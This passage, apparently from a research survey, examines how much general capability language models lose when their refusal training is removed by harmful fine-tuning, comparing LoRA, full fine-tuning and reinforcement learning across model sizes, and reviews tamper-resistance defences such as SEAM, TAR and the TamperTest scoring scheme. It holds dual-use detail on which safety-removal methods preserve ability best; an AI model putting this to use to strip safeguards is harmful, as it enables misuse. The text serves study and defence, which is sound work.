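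Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studied networks whose weights did move far and still found more forgetting where the curvature was sharper, so the link between curvature and forgetting seems to hold even where the approximation may not. A chat model may also not be at a minimum of the loss for every old ability, since instruction tuning and safety training have already moved its weights from where pretraining left them. A small update could then raise or lower a score in proportion to the update's size, which might account for some of the small gains that Yang and colleagues found in 2023.

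The original training also affects how much a model forgets. Mirzadeh and colleagues taught small networks two image-recognition tasks in a row and varied whether the training for each task favoured wide, gently curved valleys. Forgetting of the first task measured 1.6 when the training for both tasks favoured them and 19.4 when neither did. It was 4.8 when only the first task's training favoured them and 12.5 when only the second's did, so the way the network learned the first task mattered more. If language models behave similarly, two models could lose different amounts of ability from the same fine-tuning because their original training differed.

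### What LoRA restricts

*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) points out that the loss on old tasks depends only on where the weights end up, whatever method moved them there. LoRA can therefore reduce forgetting only by changing the weights differently from full fine-tuning. It adds the product BA of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain

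2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers, or 0.78% as many as W.

LoRA can alter every number in W because it adds the product BA, which has the same dimensions as W. Its changes are therefore not limited to less than 1% of the model, although the low rank forces the 16.8 million changes to W to follow a simple pattern.

The low rank also does not limit how strongly the model's behaviour changes. If full fine-tuning shifts the matrix's output by 0.1 for every input of length 1, the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. A rank-1 change of the same overall size shifts the output by 6.4 for inputs of length 1 that point in one particular direction, and by nothing for inputs at right angles to it. Such a change could remove refusals cleanly if only harmful requests pointed in that direction, but it would do a lot of damage if algebra problems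 did too.

LoRA limits the number of directions an update can take, but whether this protects old abilities depends on which directions remain. *PLATE* (2026) proves that the worst-case forgetting from a small update depends on the sharpest curvature among the available directions. The new examples determine which directions LoRA uses, and the method does not favour those with low curvature. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial drop on old tasks, and that adding a penalty based on curvature improved the old-task score by about 4 percentage points.

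*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) suggests that size also matters for LoRA, with forgetting setting in abruptly once the LoRA update passes a certain size. This result comes from a simplified model of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

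The best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it used the Llama 2-7B base model from 2023. It trained the model on code and on mathematics, and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives that average, as a percentage, after training on about 110,000 programming questions and answers. Guessing would score about 33%.

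| Method | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 60.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 44.6 | 41.4 |

Full fine-tuning did more damage in one pass than rank-16 LoRA did in eight. After 16 passes, the fully fine-tuned model was only 8 points above guessing. At rank 256, the squared relationship stops working somewhere between eight and sixteen passes. Compared with the score after one pass, the loss was 2.4 points after four passes, 10.3 after eight and 13.8 after sixteen. Going from four passes to eight roughly quadrupled the loss, but going from eight to sixteen raised it by only about a third.

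A method that learns less will forget less, so the fairest comparison is between models that learned the same amount. On code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning by this comparison. Rank-256 LoRA solved 49.8% of a set of coding problems after four passes through the training data, and full fine-tuning solved 49.7% after eight. At those points, the LoRA model scored 63.1 on the old tasks and the fully fine-tuned model scored 44.6.

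LoRA had much less of an advantage in limiting forgetting when the models were trained on mathematics or on a broad mixture of data. After 16 passes over the mathematics data, rank-256 LoRA scored 56.7 on the old tasks and full fine-tuning scored 55.9. Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better balance of learning and forgetting for mathematics. Neither method forgot much on the mixture of conversations, science, mathematics and code, where full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than LoRA after two passes and slightly lower after six.

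*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found less forgetting under LoRA when both methods fitted the new task equally well. But on RoBERTa, a small, older language model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high. LoRA's advantage therefore appears to depend on keeping the weight updates small.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, provided that it covers all the layers. According to the article, LoRA falls behind only when the examples contain more information than the added matrices can hold. The article cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains at most about 1 bit per token.

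By that reckoning, the 131,072 numbers in the example above could hold about 262,000 bits, and a model has many such matrices. The 100 examples that Yang and colleagues used would contain only about 50,000 bits, even at 500 tokens each. Safety removal is therefore unlikely to exhaust LoRA's capacity. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning from 73 million tokens of code, but Yang's dataset is far smaller, so there is little reason to expect limited capacity to preserve refusals.

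Thinking Machines measured only how well models learned the new task, so its article doesn't show which method causes less forgetting. If models learn almost identically with either method on small datasets, they might also forget similar amounts, but that would need testing.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Most safety removal uses supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it writes itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two by training Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Under reinforcement learning, scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. Models given supervised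 training did about as well on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell substantially, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than it needs to be changed by supervised training. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which compares the probability p that the original model gives each possible answer with the probability q that the new model gives it:

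KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in one wording 30% of the time, and correctly in a second wording 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer tends to keep the two wordings in their original ratio of three to one. If correct answers rise to 99%, the divergence from the original model is about 2.1. Supervised training on examples that all use the second wording might raise that wording to 98%, leaving 1% for the first wording and 1% for wrong answers. The model is still correct 99% of the time, but the divergence is about 3.2.

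Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

They also constructed the set of labels that would make the classifier perfectly accurate with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting apparently depends on which answers the model learns to give, and reinforcement learning does well because it starts from answers the model was already likely to give. Penalising wrong answers, another feature of reinforcement learning, made little difference. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well.

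These results don't fit the second-order argument well. If the argument held exactly, the best predictor of forgetting would be the change in each weight, scaled by the curvature of the old task's loss. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a measure of this kind on the classifier, and it explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks forgot little after large weight changes, and others forgot after small ones. The formula is useful for explaining why bigger steps are riskier, but it doesn't reliably predict how much capability a particular run will lose.

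The KL result doesn't fully carry over to safety removal either. A model that goes from refusing 98% of harmful requests to refusing 2% has a divergence of at least 3.7 on those requests, however gently it was trained. If forgetting always rose with divergence in the same way, removing refusals completely would always cause substantial forgetting, but several experiments have found almost no change in benchmark scores. Qi and colleagues found most of the change in the opening words of an answer, and perhaps a shift there disturbs other abilities less than an equally large shift spread over the whole answer. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why divergence on a new task disrupts old knowledge.

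### Direct comparisons in safety removal

Feng and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and measured both harm and ability. Their supervised runs caused the large arithmetic losses described earlier. The table gives percentages for the three models before and after reinforcement learning, with unsafe answers again counted on the StrongREJECT prompts.

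| Model | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 9.3 → 72.5 | 81.0 → 78.8 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 44.9 → 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5.8 → 78.6 | 89.4 → 89.2 | 70.4 → 72.4 | 57.2 → 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.1 → 83.7 | 73.0 → 75.0 | 52.0 → 52.6 | 42.6 → 41.4 |

After reinforcement learning, no score fell by more than 2.2 points, and each model gave more unsafe answers than it did after any of the supervised runs. The contrast is greatest for the 7B Qwen model, which scored 89.2% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and 33.2% after medium-strength supervised training. On the WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues had reworded as malicious requests, it scored 65% after reinforcement learning and 52% after the best supervised run. All three models would easily meet TamperBench's limit on lost ability. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to remove gpt-oss's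 refusals, and likewise reported little lost capability.

The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning included a small explicit penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the supervised training did not. The penalty may partly explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without one, which suggests that the penalty wasn't the main cause. The supervised models also learned to imitate a fixed set of answers, and better-written answers might have done less harm. Feng and colleagues were presenting a defence against reinforcement learning, so they had a reason to emphasise its dangers.

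Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning that report both harm and ability are rare, and the few that exist don't isolate the effect of the method:

- The nearly equal StrongREJECT scores that Hossain and colleagues found for the two methods come only from models that stayed within the same 10% limit. They show that either method can succeed within that allowance, and not which one loses less. Without the limit, full fine-tuning produced the collapse of Qwen3-8B.
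- Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment with LoRA and report that it forgot less but also removed less of the safety training. Supervised training still had to trade one against the other, and reinforcement learning still gave the better balance.
- Guo and colleagues, who used benign examples, found that Llama 3.1-8B lost far less on MMLU under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the opposite process, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA for teaching refusals to reasoning models. Full fine-tuning tends to make these models reason worse, a loss known as the safety tax, and the paper reports that LoRA avoids it. LoRA could plausibly remove refusals without much damage too, but adding a behaviour and removing one may require different changes to the weights.

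A fair test of LoRA against full fine-tuning would copy the comparison that Biderman and colleagues made for code. Researchers would measure several models from each method, pair models across methods that comply with the same share of harmful requests, and compare how much capability each has kept. They would also need to choose the learning rate separately for each method, because Thinking Machines found that the best rates for the two differ greatly. Using the same rate for both, as Feng and colleagues apparently did, could make LoRA seem to cause less forgetting only because it had, in effect, trained the model less.

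## Whether larger models lose less

Researchers often study safety removal on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, because small models are cheap to train. The results apply to the largest models only if capability loss doesn't change much with size.

A model can lose more capability than another and still be more capable afterwards. Suppose that removing refusals lowers a large model's score from 80 to 72 and a small model's from 40 to 38. The large model loses 10% of its score and the small one 5%, but the large model still scores nearly twice as high. A developer deciding whether to release weights cares mostly about how capable the model would be after its refusals are removed.

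There is little direct evidence on whether size matters. In the Safety Gap Toolkit, larger models' written answers lost fewer points. In Yang and colleagues' tests, average scores barely fell at either 7B or 13B. TamperBench reports only harm scores for its 32B and 70B models, and Nikolić and colleagues' comparison of Llama models up to 405B covers prompt attacks rather than fine-tuning. Most evidence on size and forgetting therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

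### Larger image networks that forgot less

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) studied mostly image classifiers. Pretrained networks learned to recognise five kinds of object, such as birds and cars, and then five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first set while learning the second, but one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

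Larger networks lost less only if they had been pretrained. The researchers think this is because pretrained networks represent different kinds of object more separately, so changing one representation disturbs the others less. On their measure of overlap, where 0 means fully separate, one network scored 0.47 with pretraining and 0.91 without it. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap.

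Results in an appendix are closer to the case of safety removal because they show how fine-tuning affected abilities learned in pretraining. The table gives percentage accuracy on the pretraining task before and after fine-tuning on images of either everyday objects or house numbers. Transformers are the design that language models use, and ResNets are an older design.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Before | After objects | After house numbers |
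|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 5.7 | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium transformer | 19.6 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| Large transformer | 86.7 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

After training on house numbers, the large transformer kept 63% of its original accuracy and the small one kept 3%. Larger ResNets kept hardly more of their original accuracy than smaller ones after the same training. The largest ResNet lost more points than the smallest (44 against 38) because it started with higher accuracy.

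### Larger language models that forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an early open-weight model, on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. Their forgetting score is the average percentage drop from the original model's result over the five stages. The last column, recalculated from their figures, gives the share of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing that remained on the reading test.

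| Parameters | MMLU before → after (%) | Forgetting score, MMLU | Reading before → after (%) | Reading margin kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 19 |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 29 |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27 |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 34 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that forgetting gets worse as models grow from 1B to 7B, but their MMLU scores don't really support this. All four models ended up at about the level of guessing, so each had lost nearly everything the test could detect. The 7.1B model fell furthest because it started highest, an explanation Luo and colleagues also suggest. The reading test is more informative because scores stayed above guessing. On that test, the largest model kept the largest share of its margin above guessing, which is weak evidence that larger models forget less.

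### How the designs could produce opposite answers

Luo and colleagues trained every size of BLOOMZ at the same learning rate, which measures the typical loss of capability. Ramasesh and colleagues measured the smallest achievable loss by trying several learning rates and stopping points for each network, then comparing the best combinations of old and new accuracy that each could reach. A large model could have better combinations available and still do badly under one fixed setting that doesn't suit it.

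The amount of training differed too. Luo and colleagues trained their models on five tasks, with three passes over each. This lowered all the models' MMLU scores to the level of guessing, so the scores can't show which model is more robust.

The difference between images and text may not explain the disagreement, because Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, which covers the whole range that Luo and colleagues tested. They trained the models on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger ones reached better combined accuracy on the two. They call this result preliminary. It's also weaker evidence than the image results, since a larger model already predicts both kinds of text better and could score higher on the combination without forgetting any less.

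### Later studies of ordinary fine-tuning

The most systematic evidence that size helps comes from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fully fine-tuned models of five sizes on text from 12 domains and measured how much worse they became at predicting their pretraining text. For training on the new text alone, their results fit the formula

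rise in loss = A × D^β / N^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning text, and the other letters are constants that depend on the domain. For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Leaving aside the small constant E, a model ten times larger would forget 0.18 times as much (10^−0.74), while ten times more text would double the forgetting. The benefit of size varies a lot between domains. For general web text, α is only 0.32.

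The largest model in the study had 1.27 billion parameters, so applying the formula to a 70B model means extrapolating to a model 55 times larger. The study measured prediction loss, and the same rise in loss could affect arithmetic and general knowledge quite differently.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) instead attributes the same trend to larger models getting fewer training tokens per parameter. In Pythia, a family of models built for research, forgetting fell from as much as 3.1 nats (the unit of prediction loss) at 160 million parameters to about 0.1 at 12 billion. Large models forgot too when they were trained for longer, so the paper calls their forgetting "deferred rather than absent". *The Importance of Being Lazy* cites a similar earlier result, in which longer training eliminated the advantage of larger networks.

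The Apple formula only partly agrees. If the model and the fine-tuning text both grow tenfold, the tokens per parameter stay the same, but the formula still predicts 36% as much forgetting for scientific papers. The formula describes each model only at the point where it best predicted new text from the domain. Forgetting kept rising when Bethune and colleagues trained past that point.

When the goal is to remove safety training, delaying the loss of capability may be nearly as good as preventing it. A hundred examples of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens, which is one token for every 20,000 parameters of a 1B model and one for about every 8 million parameters of a 405B model. If those examples are enough to stop models of either size from refusing, nobody has a reason to train the larger model long enough for it to lose that capability. The advantage shrinks if larger models need more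 training before they stop refusing.

Shenfeld and colleagues, however, found no advantage for larger models when they repeated their supervised training on science questions with models of several sizes. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of their earlier performance when trained to high accuracy on the new task.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models than most forgetting studies do. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material with the same setup. They measured the changes on 28 benchmarks and, for most abilities, found no consistent relationship between model size and the change. The clearest exception was citing sources correctly, where smaller models lost more. Losses in mathematics were also worst in the small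 and medium models.

In their results, training the 80B Qwen model on legal data raised its MMLU-Pro score by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but its performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4%. Researchers who checked only the usual English benchmarks could easily conclude that fine-tuning doesn't damage a model of this size.

### Other differences between small and large models

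Even when a larger model does lose less, its size may not be the reason.

Training method often changes with model size, because LoRA's lower memory use matters most for large models. Lermen and colleagues' 70B model kept its MMLU score under LoRA, while Guo and colleagues' 8B Llama lost many points under full fine-tuning. Much of this difference probably comes from the method rather than size, because the 8B model lost far less under LoRA.

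Larger models also start nearer the top of most tests, which makes losses in points hard to compare. In the Safety Gap Toolkit, training on harmful examples lowered the quality rating of the 1B Llama from 80 to 58 and that of the 405B Llama from 97 to 92. In points, the small model lost more than four times as much. Converted to log-odds, the two losses are almost equal:

1B: ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 1.06
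405B: ln(0.97 / 0.03) − ln(0.92 / 0.08) ≈ 1.03

In log-odds, the other Llama models lost between 1.0 and 1.8, with no clear trend by size. Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the most (1.39). These results don't rule out an effect of size, because the ratings are a judge's averages rather than shares of correct answers, and near the top of the rating scale a single point changes the log-odds a lot. But the apparent advantage of large models in the toolkit depends heavily on measuring losses in points, and there is no obvious reason to prefer points to log-odds.

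Models of different sizes have usually also had different post-training. The toolkit's Llama series, for instance, mixes releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Luo and colleagues compared two models of the same size by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after general instruction tuning, on their five tasks. LLaMA's forgetting score on MMLU was 34.6 and Alpaca's was 18.1. That gap is nearly twice the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models, so earlier training can evidently matter more than a sixfold difference in size.

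Differences between model families can be just as large. After supervised training on legal data, Thede and colleagues found that the length and detail of answers fell by 39% for Gemma and 36% for Llama but only 3% for Qwen. These differences also complicate their comparison of sizes, because their group of large models contains a Llama and a Qwen but no Gemma. An average for large models therefore leaves out a family that often lost a lot of capability.

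Size has become harder to define because many of the largest open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. In CapTrack, the 80B Qwen model has this design, and the other six models use all their weights for every token. Fine-tuning might affect a mixture-of-experts model more like a smaller model, or it might leave intact the experts that the fine-tuning examples seldom use.

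A fairer comparison would fine-tune models of several sizes from one release with the same method, tune the training settings for each size, and compare the models at the same compliance rate. The benchmarks would also need to be hard enough for the largest model and easy enough for the smallest to show a loss in either.

### What evaluators measured on Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes' report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives no results for a version with the refusals removed, so it doesn't show how much capability a model of this size would lose without them.

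K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

The institutes might not have learned much more by testing a stripped version of K3 on these tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its scores already reflect its ability rather than its refusals. Those scores could serve as the baseline for a comparison with a stripped version, and the network attack is the kind of long task on which a small loss of reliability should show up. The institutes did switch off the closed American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but this doesn't change the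 weights, so it can't cause forgetting.

Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, tested K3 in two hosted configurations. The misalignment and persuasion it measured differed several-fold between the two, and it warns that some refusal and knowledge figures reflect the hosting provider's filters as well as the model. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would require running both versions on the same setup, because a change in filters could otherwise look like a change in ability.

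Some independent evaluators do test models without refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the US military academy, describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that included open-weight models with their refusals ablated. The pilot found that these models had almost no guardrails left. This result concerns the models' willingness to comply. Measuring their capability loss would also require scores for the same models before the ablation.

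## Defences that try to make removal costly

In most of the experiments so far, any loss of capability was a side effect of fine-tuning, and careful training could keep it small. Some researchers want to make the loss large and hard to avoid. They give a model extra training before release so that anyone who later fine-tunes it for harm either fails or ends up with a much weaker model.

### The first self-destructing models

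Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the idea. Despite the name, they didn't want the whole model to break. Pretraining gives a model a head start on almost any new task, and they wanted to take that head start away for one harmful task. They define it as

head start = best score from the pretrained model − best score from a model with random weights

where both models get the same examples and the same number of attempts. If the head start is zero or less, an attacker with little data gains nothing by using the released model.

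One method simulates the attack during training. It trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, then adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained the same way would do worse. It also keeps the model good at a permitted task, because otherwise the process could erase everything the model has learned.

One test of this kind of defence used a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. A simulated attacker who tried 50 training configurations did about as well at the blocked task as when starting from random weights, while the model could still learn to identify professions. This is a small demonstration with one pair of tasks. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples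 of it.

### How SEAM ties harmful learning to damage

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed a defence called SEAM to ruin the whole model if someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. Before release, they train the model to minimise a sum of three losses:

total = unlearning loss + α × preservation loss + β × self-destruct loss

The constants α and β set how much weight the second and third losses get.

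The self-destruct loss does the main work. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient on harmful examples g and the gradient on ordinary examples h. The self-destruct loss is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A harmful fine-tuning step of size η changes the loss on ordinary examples by roughly

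−η × |g| × |h| × cosine

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the step size η is 0.1. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the step lowers the loss on ordinary examples by 0.05, and if it is −0.5, the step raises that loss by the same amount. SEAM pushes the cosine down so that learning to comply with harmful requests also makes the model worse at ordinary examples.

In an ordinary model, small updates do little damage because the loss on old tasks is almost flat. SEAM gives that loss a slope, so the attacker's updates can raise it from the first step. But the cosine controls only the direction of the slope. If the slope is very gentle, the early damage will still be small.

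The unlearning loss makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. An attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps to make it comply with harmful requests, and each extra step damages the model further. The preservation loss trains the model to refuse those requests, which keeps the unlearning from ruining the model before release. Wang and colleagues found that training on these refusals protected general ability better than training on ordinary examples did.

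Minimising the cosine exactly would require knowing how every weight affects the gradient for every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect by nudging the weights and measuring how the gradients change. They prove an upper limit on the error of this estimate. The limit shrinks as the nudge gets smaller, but too small a nudge causes numerical problems.

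Other versions of the model were each trained with one loss left out. Without the self-destruct loss, the model's ability hardly fell under attack, so this loss causes the collapse. The collapse was milder without the unlearning loss, and without the preservation loss the defence itself reduced the model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

### SEAM before and after attack

The table gives results for Llama 2-7B-Chat with and without SEAM. Harmfulness is an automated classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, and ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Both are percentages. The results after fine-tuning are averages over 20 runs.

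| Strength of harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, original | Ability, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The original model became very harmful and lost at most two points, which is the usual result on multiple-choice tests. The SEAM model mostly kept refusing and lost only a few points under weak fine-tuning, but under the strongest fine-tuning it fell to about the level of guessing and its answers turned into strings of disconnected words. GPT-4o judged at most 2% of the SEAM model's answers harmful at any fine-tuning strength, so the low harmfulness doesn't seem to be a quirk of the classifier.

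SEAM also worked when Wang and colleagues built it with examples from seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from others. Harmfulness never rose above 12%. They have not tested SEAM on very large models, and they leave some kinds of attack designed to get around it to future work.

*CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar defence, tested on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It argues that trying to erase only the harmful knowledge is futile, and that a defence should instead make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's basic command of language.

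Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed SEAM model is extremely hard to repair. This matters less when the weights are public, because an attacker who ruins one copy loses only that training run and can start again from the original download. The defence therefore has to make nearly every attempt fail, and an average over a few chosen attacks can't show that it does. Collapse would be a stronger deterrent on a company's fine-tuning service, where the customer never holds the weights and has to pay for each attempt.

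### TAR and the aim of staying safe

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) also simulates attacks, but for a different purpose, which is to produce a model that stays safe after an attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it mainly to prevent access to hazardous knowledge, and also tried it on refusals.

For hazardous knowledge, they first scramble the model's internal representations of dangerous text. They then run simulated fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjust its original weights to minimise

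λ₁ × (how unsafe the model is after the attack) + λ₂ × (how much ability the model has lost before the attack)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. How to measure "unsafe" turned out to matter a lot. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, but this hindered only the first few steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead reward the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text, and this eventually held throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they reward the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

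SEAM's training objective rewards a loss of general ability after an attack. TAR's neither rewards nor prevents this loss, so TAR can cause much the same collapse. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR successfully resists an attack, the model's general accuracy also ends up low. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's ability as the attacker's problem.

In its developers' tests, TAR worked well at stopping attackers from recovering hazardous knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally answers 70.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 attacks, while models with four other defences recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 72.5% of test prompts and the TAR model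 to 63.9%.

### Scoring a model that is safe because it is useless

A test that measured only safety would give a high score to a defence that destroyed the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed avoid this in TamperTest by using the area under the curve of safety times capability as the score.

In this invented example, three models all start with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6. The area is calculated by joining the three points with straight lines and setting the length of the whole attack to 1.

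| What happens during the attack | Start | Halfway | End | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| The model regains hazardous knowledge | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.27 |
| The model collapses | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.22 |

The collapsed model is the safest of the three at the end, since it gets 90% of the hazardous questions wrong. TamperTest does not count collapse as success and gives this model the lowest score, below even the model that became dangerous.

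Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each point, instead of multiplying their averages, so that a model gets credit only for being safe and capable at the same time. In the example, multiplying the averages would raise the collapsed model's score from 0.22 to 0.23, because it would combine the model's early capability with its later safety.

TAR's result resembles the invented collapse. Its safety score averaged 0.917 over the attack, and its capability score averaged 0.144. Random guessing would score about 0.75 and 0.25, so the TAR model answered both hazardous and harmless questions less accurately than chance. It had probably stopped giving valid answers to many of them. Two other defended versions of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and 0.297, close to the 0.316 of an undefended Llama 3.1 8B.

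Whether TamperTest's penalty is fair depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants people to be able to adapt the model safely should count a collapse as a failure, but one who only wants to deny attackers a useful tool should count it as a success. In the second case, SEAM would lose points on TamperTest for doing what its designers intended. Multiplying safety by capability also gives a score that doesn't show which of them was low. A guessing model scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and a capable model that gets 70% of the hazardous questions right scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, although only the second could help anyone do harm. Dahlgren and Muhamed solve this problem by also reporting safety and capability separately, and their formula lets a developer weight the two differently.

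### Damage to honest users

A defence meant to hinder harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models might also hinder some legitimate fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that an honest user whose training data includes some of the restricted material could end up with a poor model, and they say this could make TAR harder to use in practice. A company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers to help develop vaccines, for example, could be affected.

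Harmless fine-tuning can still work on a TAR model. After training on economics texts, one model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology questions rose by only two points. But this was an easy case, because economics has little in common with biology.

The evidence for SEAM is better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on ordinary examples with up to 20% harmful ones mixed in. Its ability stayed at about 51%, and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model. They also fine-tuned it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is closer to the vaccine company's situation. Its ability rose slightly, and it refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%.

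Judging by the mixed-data test, a careless user seems unlikely to destroy a SEAM model by accident. However, that test used only the second-weakest of the five strengths in the table, and the total collapse appeared at the two strongest. An honest user who trains heavily on sensitive material could still cause that collapse.

### Ability lost before any attack

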